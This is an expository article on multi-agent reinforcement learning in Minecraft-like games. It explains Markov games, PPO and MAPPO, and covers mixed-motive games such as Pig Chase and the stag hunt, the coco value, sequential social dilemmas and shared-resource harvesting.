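# Cooperation and competition in multiplayer games as a testbed for multi-agent reinforcement learning

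## Learning agents in a shared game world

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. An agent is a program that receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Researchers do much of this work in video games because a game comes with a world, a list of possible actions and often a score. One of these games is Minecraft, in which many players can share a world made of blocks that they dig up, carry off and rearrange.

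### One agent and one pickaxe

The basic terms are easiest to explain with a single agent that has to gather wood, make a table and make a pickaxe. These are typical opening moves in Minecraft and in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional imitation that Hafner introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021). In Crafter, the player collects wood from trees, places a table and stands near it to make a pickaxe. The pickaxe requires one unit of wood, according to the recipes in *CrafterDojo* (2025), a set of research tools for the game. Without a pickaxe, the player cannot mine the stone needed to make a furnace and iron tools and eventually collect diamonds.

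At every step the agent receives an *observation*. In Crafter this is a small picture of the ground, nine cells wide and seven high, centered on the agent, with its health and belongings shown underneath. The picture covers 63 of the map's 4,096 cells. The agent then chooses one of 17 *actions*, such as moving, sleeping, interacting with whatever is in front of it, or making a particular tool. Trying to make a pickaxe without wood does nothing. The game gives a *reward* of +1 the first time in an episode that the agent reaches any of 22 milestones, including collecting wood, placing a table and making a pickaxe. It also deducts 0.1 for each health point lost and adds 0.1 for each one regained. An episode ends when the agent dies or after 10,000 steps.

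The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed. The policy is usually a neural network that maps the observation to a probability for each action. Since the observation leaves out nearly all of the map, researchers often give the network a memory, so that a lake the agent passed two hundred steps ago can still affect where it goes when it needs water.

What the agent tries to maximise is its *return*, the sum of its rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted. Samvelyan (2025), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, gives the usual formula, which in slightly different letters is:

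Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent earns its three rewards on its 10th, 30th and 35th actions. Its return from the start is 0.99⁹ + 0.99²⁹ + 0.99³⁴, or about 2.37. An agent that earns the same rewards 100 steps later has a return of about 0.87.

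A new agent acts more or less at random and will sometimes hit a tree by luck. It learns by making the actions that led to a high return more probable. Samvelyan notes that PPO (proximal policy optimisation) has become the standard algorithm for this. PPO trains two networks together, the policy and a critic that estimates how much return to expect from a given situation. If an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, the algorithm makes that action more likely, and if worse, less likely. PPO also limits each update to keep one lucky episode from ruining a policy that mostly worked. Once the probability of an action has moved by more than a set fraction from its old value, pushing it further in the same direction brings no gain.

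Learning all this takes a lot of practice. In Hafner's tests, PPO trained for one million steps and reached an average return of 4.2, compared with 14.3 for human experts. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained PPO for a billion steps in a faster copy of the game, and it averaged 90 per cent of the best possible reward.

### Adding other players

When a second player joins the same world, what one player gets depends on what the other does. If the second player mines the nearest iron, the first has to look further away. If it puts down a table, the first can use that table and save the wood.

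The standard model of such a situation is the *Markov game*, which some authors call a stochastic game. If each player sees only part of the world, the game is partially observable. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, build the model from the following parts:

- n players, of whom i stands for any one.
- S, the set of states. A state s is a complete description of the world at one moment: every block, every player's position, every inventory.
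- Aᵢ, the set of actions open to player i. All the players act at the same step, and their actions together form the joint action **a** = (a₁, …, aₙ).
- P(s′ | s, **a**), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the players take the joint action **a**.
- Rᵢ(s, **a**), the reward that player i can expect from that joint action in that state.
- O(s, i), the part of the state that player i observes.
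- γ, the discount factor, as before.

The test games in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) follow this model, but the agents must also discover the rules by playing.

Each player wants a policy (written πᵢ) with a high expected return, but that return is a function of every policy in the game:

Jᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, **a**ₜ) ]

The E means an average over chance, both in the world and in the players' choices. Which policy is best for player i depends on the policies of its *co-players*, the other agents in the game, whether they help or compete. A set of policies in which each player's policy is a best reply to the others is a Nash equilibrium. A game can have many Nash equilibria, including some that are poor for everyone.

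Markov games are classified by their reward functions. In a shared-reward game, all players receive the same reward. In a zero-sum game, the rewards add up to zero, so one player's gain is another's loss. A general-sum game places no restriction on how the rewards are related, so players can have mixed motives, with interests that partly agree and partly conflict.

The same world can host different kinds of game, depending on how rewards are assigned. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) presents Craftax-MA, a Minecraft-like game in which either each agent is rewarded only for its own milestones or every agent is rewarded for anyone's. As the researchers added agents, returns fell under both settings, but they fell more when rewards were shared. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of working out whose action earned a shared reward.

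### What training assumes about the other players

The simplest way to train several agents is *independent learning*. Each agent runs a single-agent algorithm, usually PPO, on its own observations and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Amato (2024) points out in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that any single-agent method will do. The approach works in principle for cooperative, competitive and mixed games, and it is the only option when the agents cannot train together beforehand. Its weakness is that it assumes a fixed environment, while co-players that are also learning keep changing what an agent's actions lead to. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this problem, known as non-stationarity, among the main difficulties of the field.

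At the other extreme, a single policy could observe everything and control all the agents. But if each agent has 17 actions, four agents have 17⁴, or 83,521, joint actions, and each additional agent multiplies that number by 17. The usual compromise is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, the algorithm may use all the agents' observations, the true state of the world and even the other agents' policies. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations alone. MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO, does this by giving information from all the agents to the critic, which is needed only during training, while each policy receives only its own agent's observations.

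This approach assumes that someone can collect every player's information while the players learn, which is easier to accept for a team with one owner than for rivals. Amato thinks the approach fits cooperative games most naturally, but says it can also be used in competitive or mixed games, depending on what information the agents can plausibly have. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* that it is the dominant method in the games they surveyed, although Minecraft researchers use both it and independent learning.

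More information in training does not guarantee a better score. Al Omari and colleagues compared algorithms in Craftax-Coop, a shared-reward game in which three agents have fixed roles as miner, forager and warrior. Over a billion steps, MAPPO, whose critic sees the whole team, learned fastest at first but finished with the lowest return, slightly below independent PPO. Yet its agents traded the most, and its miner more often gave the warrior the stone needed to make a sword. With three runs per algorithm and small gaps between the final scores, the ranking may not mean much. The trading result is more interesting because it suggests that a team-wide critic can encourage cooperation that is barely reflected in the total score.

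In *self-play*, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponents are always about as good as it is and improve as it does. Programs that reached the top level in backgammon and Go learned this way. The assumption is that the agent will meet players like itself. Samvelyan warns that even in two-player zero-sum games, where self-play has had its great successes, learning can cycle, with the agent forgetting how to beat its earlier versions.

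A common remedy is to keep earlier versions of the agent and continue training against them. Choosing each version equally often wastes many games on weak opponents, so some researchers favour the hard ones. For instance, they might weight each old version by (1 − x)², where x is the agent's chance of beating it. An evenly matched opponent is then chosen 25 times as often as one the agent beats nine times in ten.

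### Getting agents into Minecraft

Agents in multiplayer Minecraft can both cooperate and compete. Players start by making tools and shelters from wood and stone, and go on to mine rarer materials, farm, trade, build and fight. They can work together to put up a large building or defend it against the game's monsters, but they can also compete for the same resources or attack each other. Li and colleagues note that the game sets no condition for winning or losing. Whoever sets up the experiment therefore has to define the reward, which determines whether the agents play a shared-reward, zero-sum or general-sum game.

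Microsoft, the company behind Minecraft, has its own platform for AI research in the game, called Project Malmo. *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation* (Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues, 2016) presents it as a layer on top of Minecraft that supports experiments from navigation and survival to collaboration. According to Microsoft, it consists of a modification to the Java version of Minecraft and code through which agents sense and act. Researchers can write the agents in any programming language. *The Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in MalmÖ (MARLÖ) Competition* (Perez-Liebana, Kramer and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest built on Malmo with three multi-agent games. The organisers could vary the weather, block types and size of the playing area, and they kept the final versions of the games secret so that entrants could not train for them.

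A second route is PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer*, an open-source JavaScript library for writing bots that join a Minecraft server as players. It has commands for digging, building, crafting, using chests, attacking and chatting, and a bot can look up the blocks around it directly instead of interpreting a picture. This suits agents that run on large language models, which produce text and code more readily than key presses. *Gated Coordination for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration in Minecraft Game* (2026) has two language-model systems as baselines, both of which use Mineflayer for low-level movement, and *PillagerBench* (2025) uses the library for matches between teams.

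In *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (2026), the model picks a high-level action, the software matches it to ready-made JavaScript, and the bot carries it out. The model then receives a structured report on the bot's status, which it uses for the next decision. The game keeps running while the model decides, so an action chosen too slowly may no longer fit the situation. For this reason, the framework measures delay as well as accuracy.

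Many language-model agents work from a prompt and do no reinforcement learning inside the game. Researchers are now combining the two approaches. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) compares prompt-based teams with teams that use actor-critic methods (a policy plus a critic, as in PPO), including one with a centralised critic. In its Minecraft games, each agent has only its local view and the messages it receives.

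The third route is to replace Minecraft with a faster imitation. Craftax, by Matthews and colleagues, began as a rewrite of Crafter in JAX, a library that lets Python code run on graphics processors. The game and the learning algorithm share one chip, which can run thousands of copies of the world in parallel. The rewrite is about 250 times as fast as the original. It can run a billion steps in less than an hour, while a human player would need more than six years without a break. The full version of Craftax adds dungeons and magic, and increases the kinds of creature from 3 to 19.

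The multi-agent versions are also fast. Al Omari and colleagues ran four agents for 250 million steps in 57 minutes on a single processor. These versions also keep much of Minecraft's social interaction. In Craftax-Coop, an agent can broadcast a request for stone or food that lasts ten steps, and a teammate who has some can hand it over from any distance. Agents can also injure their teammates by accident and revive them when they die. To run this fast, the games limit the world to flat grids with a fixed list of things to do.

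Minecraft itself has no such list, and no teams unless the players form them. Two players who wall off a village together may later compete for the iron beneath it, then cooperate again when monsters attack. Li and colleagues say the multiplayer game is unpredictable because roles are not always fixed and "players can switch between collaboration and competition".

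## What makes a game mixed-motive

In a mixed-motive game, each player needs the other's help but may lose when the other gains. For example, two players might wall off a village together and later race each other for the iron beneath it, so they are neither quite partners nor quite opponents. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he found no good word for the relationship between such players. "Mixed" describes that relationship, since each player may know exactly what it wants.

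Schelling used a scene from Sherlock Holmes to distinguish mixed-motive games from two simpler kinds. Holmes and his enemy Moriarty are on separate trains, unable to communicate, and each has to decide whether to get off at the next station. The game is pure conflict if Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one. It is pure coordination if both win by getting off at the same station, whichever it is. This version is still hard, because each has to guess what the other will guess. The game is mixed-motive if they must meet to win anything, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty at another, so they need each other but disagree about where to meet.

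He also gave a test for any two-player game, in which each possible outcome is a point on a graph with one player's payoff on each axis. The points lie on a downward-sloping line in pure conflict and on an upward-sloping line in pure coordination. In a mixed-motive game, at least one pair of points slopes up and at least one pair slopes down, so some changes in outcome would benefit both players and others would benefit one at the other's expense.

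Pure conflict, in which the players' total payoff is the same whatever they do, is a rare special case. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, generated 1,000 two-player games with random payoffs and found few in which that total was close to constant.

The usual classification of Markov games by their reward functions mostly agrees with Schelling's. *VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026), for example, calls a game mixed-motive if it is neither shared-reward nor zero-sum. But if one of two teammates always receives double the other's reward, the game is mixed-motive under this definition even though both players rank the outcomes the same way. Schelling's test depends on those rankings, so it classifies the game as pure coordination, which seems right.

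### Stag hunt, prisoner's dilemma and chicken

The best-known mixed-motive games are *social dilemmas*, in which each player has some reason to act selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. In the simplest ones, two players each choose once between cooperating and defecting. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use the customary letters for a player's four possible payoffs:

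- R, the reward when both cooperate
- S, the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector
- T, the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator
- P, the punishment when both defect

| Game | R | S | T | P | Order | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | R > T > P > S | Fear |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | T > R > P > S | Greed and fear |
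| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | T > R > S > P | Greed |

In all three games, mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection (R > P) and cooperating with a defector (R > S). It also beats taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S), although Hughes and colleagues treat this condition as optional because some experimenters use games that violate it. Players must also have at least one reason to defect, either greed or fear. Greed means that exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with one (T > R). Fear means that defecting against a defector yields more than cooperating with one (P > S).

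In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Neither gains by abandoning a partner who is sure to turn up. With the payoffs above, a hunter should go for the stag if the other is more likely than not to do so. In chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and the one who swerves loses face. A driver there, by contrast, should swerve (cooperate) only if the other will probably drive on. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

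### Pig Chase

In 2017, Microsoft turned the stag hunt into a Minecraft game called Pig Chase and held a contest for agents to play it. Two agents and a pig share a small pen with an exit on either side. According to Microsoft's *Malmo Collaborative AI Challenge*, the agents move in turns and lose 1 point for each step. If they corner the pig, each receives 25 points. *HogRider* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which describes the winning agent, adds that only the first agent to reach an exit receives the 5 points for leaving, and that this ends the episode. An episode also ends after 25 steps.

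If step costs are ignored and a joint chase always succeeds, the payoffs are as follows, with the first agent's points before the second's:

| | Second agent chases | Second agent leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent chases** | 25, 25 | 0, 5 |
| **First agent leaves** | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |

The 2.5 in the last cell is each agent's average score if both head for an exit and are equally likely to get there first and earn 5 points. The game is mixed-motive by Schelling's test because both agents prefer (25, 25) to (5, 0), but they disagree about which of (5, 0) and (0, 5) is better. In the letters used above, R is 25, T is 5, P is 2.5 and S is 0, which is the order of a stag hunt.

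How much trust does the chase require? Let p be the probability that the partner chases. Chasing then earns 25p on average. Leaving earns 5 if the partner chases and 2.5 if it does not, or 5p + 2.5(1 − p). Chasing is better when

25p > 2.5 + 2.5p, or p > 1/9.

An agent should therefore chase even if it thinks its partner will probably leave. If a joint chase succeeds only half the time, chasing earns 12.5p, and the threshold rises to 1/4. In general, if two chasing agents catch the pig with probability q, chasing is the better choice when p is above 1/(10q − 1).

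This formula also shows that the agents' skill at catching pigs can change what kind of game they are in, even though the rules stay the same. When q falls below 0.2, a joint chase is worth less than 5 points on average, so leaving is better even with a partner who is certain to chase. As long as q is above 0.1, both agents still do better by chasing together than by racing for the exits. Pig Chase is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when q is between 0.1 and 0.2.

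Step penalties make the chase somewhat riskier. Suppose the exits are four steps away and a joint chase takes ten steps. A catch is then worth 15 points, leaving while the partner chases is worth 1, and chasing until the partner leaves loses 4. If both leave, they average −1.5. The threshold rises from 11 to about 15 per cent. If a chase lasts all 25 steps without a catch, each agent loses 25 points. Xiong and colleagues point out that the layout of the pen reduces the risk somewhat, because if the pig wanders onto an exit square, one agent can trap it alone by standing on the only grass square beside it.

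Microsoft based Pig Chase on the stag hunt and added the race for the exits. In the stag hunt on a Microsoft slide (2017), a stag is worth 5 points to each hunter and a hare is worth 1, whatever the other hunter does. Hunting the stag is therefore worthwhile only if p, the probability that the other hunter does the same, is above 1/5. Pig Chase keeps the five-to-one ratio but makes the agents compete for the smaller prize, which makes leaving less attractive and cooperation easier. Perez-Liebana and colleagues used the same ratio in their 2018 contest, with 1 point for a catch and 0.2 for an exit. *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* (2025) examines the strategies people use when they play a simplified version with an AI partner.

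### Separating the common part from the competitive part

For two players, there is an exact way to say how much of a game is cooperation and how much is competition. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, write any pair of payoffs (a, b) as a sum:

(a, b) = ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) + ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2)

The first term is the average of the two payoffs, which both players receive as if they were a team. The second is a transfer from one player to the other, and so is zero-sum. Every two-player game splits in this way, and in only one way. The split of Pig Chase, again without step costs, is:

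| Outcome | Payoffs | Common part | Competitive part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chase | 25, 25 | 25, 25 | 0, 0 |
| First leaves, second chases | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| First chases, second leaves | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Both leave, on average | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0, 0 |

A catch gives both agents the same reward. An exit gives 5 points to the agent that leaves and none to the one that stays, which is equivalent to 2.5 points for each agent plus a transfer of 2.5 from the one that stayed to the one that left. The agents' choices can change the shared part of the payoff by 22.5 points but the competitive part by at most 5, so most of what is at stake is shared.

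The common and competitive parts of a mixed-motive game cannot be played as two separate games. In the preface to the 1980 edition of his book, Schelling recalls that the British politician John Strachey had known that conflict and common interest could exist together but had assumed that they were separable. In Pig Chase, an agent that leaves while its partner is chasing the pig lowers the common part by 22.5 and raises its own competitive part by 2.5, and it cannot do one without the other.

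Kalai and Kalai use the split to work out what each player should end up with if the two can sign a binding agreement and transfer payoffs to each other. They add the best result in the team game to the *minimax value* of the zero-sum game, which is what a player can guarantee itself whatever its opponent does. They call the sum the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive. In Pig Chase it is 25 points each, since neither agent has an advantage. If the first agent stands so close to an exit that it would win any race there, it can guarantee itself 2.5 points in the zero-sum game by leaving. The coco value then becomes 27.5 for the first agent and 22.5 for the second. The agents should still catch the pig together, and the second should give the first 2.5 points for staying.

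Players can't make such a payment in Pig Chase, or in most of the games researchers use to train agents. In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors who both choose the beach make a total of $400 a day. They could make a total of $680 if one paid the other $160 to sell at the airport instead. Without a binding agreement, both go to the beach. The method also assumes that players care only about their average payoff, so that a sure 5 points and a 50% chance of 10 are equally good.

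*Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (Kalai and Kalai, 2010) notes that a game with three or more players can still be split into a common part, in which each player receives the average payoff, and a remainder that sums to zero. But a three-player zero-sum game has no simple minimax value, because what one player can secure depends on whether the other two work together.

Kalai and Kalai derived the coco value from five conditions that a fair solution should meet. *On the difficulty of extending the coco value* (2019) proves that, with more than two players, these conditions contradict each other if we add a mild condition about "dummy" players, who make no difference to the game. Any extension that meets the added condition must therefore give up one of the original five. Several extensions exist, whereas with two players there is one natural answer. *Cooperative strategic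 games* (2021) defines a value that equals the coco value when there are two players, and *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) proposes one for Markov games.

### When cooperation is a whole policy

The payoff table for Pig Chase reduces an episode to a single choice between chasing and leaving. In the game itself, an agent makes up to 25 moves, and one step towards an exit is weak evidence of its intentions, since the pig may be standing there. The agent can also change its plan after seeing what its partner begins to do. Leibo and colleagues introduced the *sequential social dilemma* for such cases, treating cooperation and defection as properties of whole policies.

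A sequential social dilemma consists of a Markov game and two separate sets of policies, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Since agents can be more or less cooperative, researchers sort policies into these sets by choosing a measure, such as how often an agent attacks, and setting two cut-offs. Policies between the cut-offs belong to neither set. Researchers then let policies from the two sets play each other and average the returns to get values for R, S, T and P. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these values meet the conditions for a social dilemma from at least some starting states.

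Leibo and colleagues tried this on two games they designed. In *Gathering*, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and a picked apple reappears after a set delay. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. Firing earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to collect apples without competition. The agents learned independently for 40 million steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps. Each used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the expected return from each possible action.

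The researchers varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a hit player stayed out. Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted.

To find the payoffs, the researchers took peaceful policies from the rich worlds and aggressive ones from the poor worlds, and matched them in pairs. Most of the versions that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed arises because an agent that removes a peaceful rival gets all the apples. Fear arises because two aggressive agents take turns knocking each other out, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets no time alone with them.

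The other game, *Wolfpack*, is closer to Pig Chase. Two wolves hunt a prey, and when either touches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Raising either the bonus for a joint catch or the distance within which a wolf is rewarded led to more joint catches. The wolves cooperated either by meeting first and hunting together or by one finding the prey and waiting for the other. Depending on the settings, the payoffs were those of a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma or chicken.

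Both games can therefore produce a prisoner's dilemma, and a payoff table would treat those versions as the same situation. Yet when Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, defection became more common in Gathering and less common in Wolfpack. They attribute this to larger networks being better at learning the harder behaviour in each game. That behaviour is selfish in Gathering, where hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and cooperative in Wolfpack, where hunting together is harder than hunting alone. This difference between the games is the study's best evidence that a payoff table leaves out something important. It also fits the arithmetic of Pig Chase, where agents that are better at joint hunting need less trust in each other.

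Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games, although patience usually makes cooperation easier to sustain in repeated matrix games. In Gathering, this is probably because an attack takes time now but yields more apples later.

One weakness of the method is that Leibo and colleagues sorted policies by the environments that produced them, so a "defector" in Gathering is an agent that learned where apples were scarce or hits did more harm. If it does badly where apples are plentiful, the cause may be partly that it learned under different conditions. The results also describe what one simple learning rule leads to, as the researchers intended, and a more sophisticated one might lead to different behavior. Even so, the idea has lasted, and *SocialJax* (2025) is a suite of test games built around it.

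Researchers have since extended the approach to larger groups, for which a two-by-two table is not enough. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) uses a *Schelling diagram*, which plots what a cooperator and a defector each earn against the number of other players who cooperate. One of its games is a stag hunt on a grid with a stag worth 10 and four hares worth 1 each. The stag requires at least two hunters on its square, and successful hunters disappear along with their prey. Agents need partners to hunt the stag but also compete for the chance to do so.

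### Teams and alliances

Schelling devised his test for two players. The obvious way to extend it to more players is to apply it to each pair and call a game mixed-motive if any pair's interests partly agree and partly conflict. Three kinds of game show how well this works.

A game in which all players share one reward is pure coordination, however badly they get in each other's way, because they all want the same outcome. Schelling notes that even a small change can create a conflict of interest, such as letting one partner threaten to sabotage the work unless the others pay. Microsoft presented Pig Chase as a collaborative game in which players work towards a common goal, but the reward for leaving makes it mixed-motive.

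Games between two teams with opposed scores are harder to classify, and researchers disagree about them. Du and colleagues call them mixed because they contain both cooperation and competition. Under the definition of Xu and colleagues, they are competitive if all the rewards add up to zero. Schelling discusses an experiment in which two teams of three played each other over a single telephone line, so that every message to a teammate also reached the opponents. He describes this as pure conflict between the teams and pure coordination within them. The pairwise test supports his description, since any two players are either complete allies or complete opponents, and they always know which. Hughes and colleagues similarly point out that when the teams are fixed, players don't face the problem of forming one.

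Team games that look purely competitive often give opponents some shared interest. In Treasure Hunt, one of the Minecraft games that Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe, whatever the winning team gains for the treasure, the losing team loses. But if a player dies, everyone on that player's team loses a point, and the rules list no matching gain for the other team. Both teams would therefore rather one team took the treasure than a player on the other team died, which gives them a small interest in common.

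The third case is a zero-sum game with three players, which is competitive by the usual definition. In a game that Hughes and colleagues call Matching, each player picks one of two actions. If all three pick the same one, they share a prize equally. If one player differs, that player gets nothing and the others get half each. The prize is constant, so subtracting a third of it from each payoff makes the game zero-sum. Suppose the third player always picks the first action. The other two can then ally by both picking the second, which gives them 1/2 each instead of 1/3. But if only one of them picks the second, that player gets nothing and the other gets 1/2.

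The two would-be allies are in a social dilemma driven by fear, with R = 1/2, T = 1/2, P = 1/3 and S = 0. This dilemma is harsher than Pig Chase, because a player that keeps matching the third player's action never does worse than one that tries to form the alliance. Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 symmetric three-player games of this type and found that in 54 per cent of them, some fixed behaviour by one player put the other two in a social dilemma.

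Whether a pair has mixed motives can therefore depend on what a third player does. If the third player in Matching chooses at random, the other two earn 5/12 each on average when they pick the same action and 1/4 each when they pick different actions. Their interests then coincide, so their part of the game becomes pure coordination.

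## Shared resources as a source of cooperation and conflict

Players in Minecraft affect each other mainly through resources and objects, such as the iron one player mines, the wheat another eats, or the table someone leaves behind. Whether one of these aligns players' interests or puts them in conflict depends largely on whether one player's use leaves less for the others, whether a player can keep others away from it, whether it regrows, and whether players can trade it.

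### Ore, wheat, tables and shelters

Economists distinguish two kinds of goods that are hard to keep others from using. Using a *common-pool resource*, such as a fishery, leaves less of it for others, while using a *public good*, such as a lighthouse, does not. Minecraft has both kinds.

| | Does use leave less for others? | Can a player keep others out? | Does it regrow? | Can players trade it? |
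|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron ore | Yes | Hardly, while it is in the ground | No | Once someone has mined it |
| Wheat field | Yes | Partly, with a fence | Yes, if someone replants it | The harvest, yes |
| Placed crafting table | No | Only by walling it in or removing it | No need, as it never wears out | Only after picking it up |
| Lit shelter | Not until it is crowded | Partly, with walls and a door | No need, as torches keep burning | No |

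Ore in the ground is a common-pool resource that does not regrow. Two players who want it have almost opposite interests, since any ore one leaves for later may go to the other. Once a player has mined it, others can get it only by trading with that player or killing them.

An unfenced wheat field is also a common-pool resource, but the players share an interest in replanting it. They disagree about who should do the work and who gets the wheat. A fence makes the field more like private property, which gives the owner good reason to look after it.

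The crafting table is close to a public good. Several players can use it at once, so the only conflict is over who spends the wood. The lit shelter is similar, because torches stop most monsters from appearing nearby and so protect everyone inside. Players are tempted to contribute too little to public goods and to take too much from a common pool. Some games combine the two problems. *Beyond the Matrix* (Hertz, Koster and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of Clean Up, in which apples grow more slowly as pollution builds up in a river. All the players want a clean river, but whoever cleans it has less time to pick apples.

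None of these classifications is permanent. A player can fence the wheat, and another player can dig under the fence.

### Two players and a stock that regrows

Suppose two players harvest from a stock that can grow to at most 100 units. In each round it grows by

0.5S(1 − S/100),

where S is the stock at the start of the round. This is the logistic model, which biologists often use for fish. Minecraft's wheat is simpler, since each plant ripens by itself once someone has sown it, but the logistic model is better for showing how overharvesting works.

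The stock grows slowly when it is small, because there is little of it to multiply, and when it is large, because it is crowded. Growth is 8 units per round at a stock of 20 or 80 and peaks at 12.5 at a stock of 50. The two players can therefore each take 6.25 units per round from a stock of 50 indefinitely.

If one player takes 10 while the other keeps taking 6.25, together they remove 16.25 per round, which is more than the stock can grow at any size.

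| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start | 50 | 46.3 | 42.4 | 38.4 | 34.0 | 28.9 | 23.0 | 15.6 | 5.9 |
| Growth | 12.5 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 11.8 | 11.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 | 6.6 | 2.8 |

The stock declines slowly at first and then faster. In the ninth round only 8.6 units are left. If the players split them equally, the greedy one ends with 84.3 units and the other with 54.3. If both had taken 10 from the start, the stock would have run out in the sixth round, leaving each with 51.7.

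Is greed worth it? That depends on how long the game lasts. Over twelve rounds, the totals are as follows, with the first player's harvest before the second's:

| | Second takes 6.25 | Second takes 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **First takes 6.25** | 75, 75 | 54.3, 84.3 |
| **First takes 10** | 84.3, 54.3 | 51.7, 51.7 |

These payoffs are ranked as in the game of chicken. In a game of fourteen rounds or more, two players who each take 6.25 per round get at least 87.5 each, and taking 6.25 is better whatever the other player does. Discounting future rewards has a similar effect to shortening the game. Even if the game never ends, a player whose partner always takes 6.25 does better by taking 10 if its discount factor is below about 0.89 per round.

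Patient agents therefore have more reason to hold back here, whereas in Gathering, the apple game from 2017, more patient agents were more aggressive. The effect of patience differs because Gathering's apples grow back after a fixed delay however many the agents pick, so a patient agent has nothing to conserve.

The table allows only two fixed harvest rates, which makes the long game look safer than it is. Stock left after the last round is worth nothing, so each player has a reason to take as much as it can just before the end, and a player who expects that has a reason to do so earlier. A restrained player can keep a greedy one from depleting the stock, but only by cutting its own harvest to 2.5, a quarter of what the greedy player takes.

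Mistakes are also hard to undo. After a single round in which one player takes 10, the stock is 46.25 and grows by 12.43. If both players then go back to taking 6.25 each, their total of 12.5 is slightly more than the growth, and the stock keeps shrinking. To restore it, they have to take less than 6.25 each for a while, so they need to watch the stock as well as each other.

### Learning to share a commons

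*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017), a paper from DeepMind, describes a commons of this kind, a grid world in which learning agents collect apples. The chance per step that an apple grows back on an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. The chance is zero with no apples nearby, 1 per cent with one or two, 5 per cent with three or four, and 10 per cent with more. A patch that the agents strip completely therefore stays bare until the episode ends, after 1,000 steps.

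As in Gathering, agents can fire a beam at each other, and here a single hit removes the victim for 25 steps. Each agent learned independently with a deep Q-network that had two hidden layers of 32 units, which is tiny by today's standards.

Individual returns are a poor measure of how such a group behaves, so Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures of the group as a whole. Let N be the number of agents, T the number of steps in an episode, Rᵢ the total reward of agent i, and 𝔼 an average over episodes.

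- Efficiency = 𝔼[Σᵢ Rᵢ / T]. This is the group's total reward per step.
- Equality = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ). This is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 1 if all agents earn the same and 1/N if one agent earns everything.
- Sustainability = 𝔼[(1/N) Σᵢ tᵢ], where tᵢ is the average time step at which agent i collects its rewards. A low value means that the harvest came early and then dried up.
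- Peace = 𝔼[NT − Σᵢ Σₜ Iᵢₜ] / T, where Iᵢₜ is 1 if agent i is in time-out at step t and 0 otherwise. This is the average number of agents in play.

In the twelve-round example above, two restrained players have an efficiency of 12.5, an equality of 1 and a sustainability of 6.5. If one of them takes 10, efficiency falls to 11.6, equality to 0.89 and sustainability to 5. Peace is 2 in both cases because neither player removes the other.

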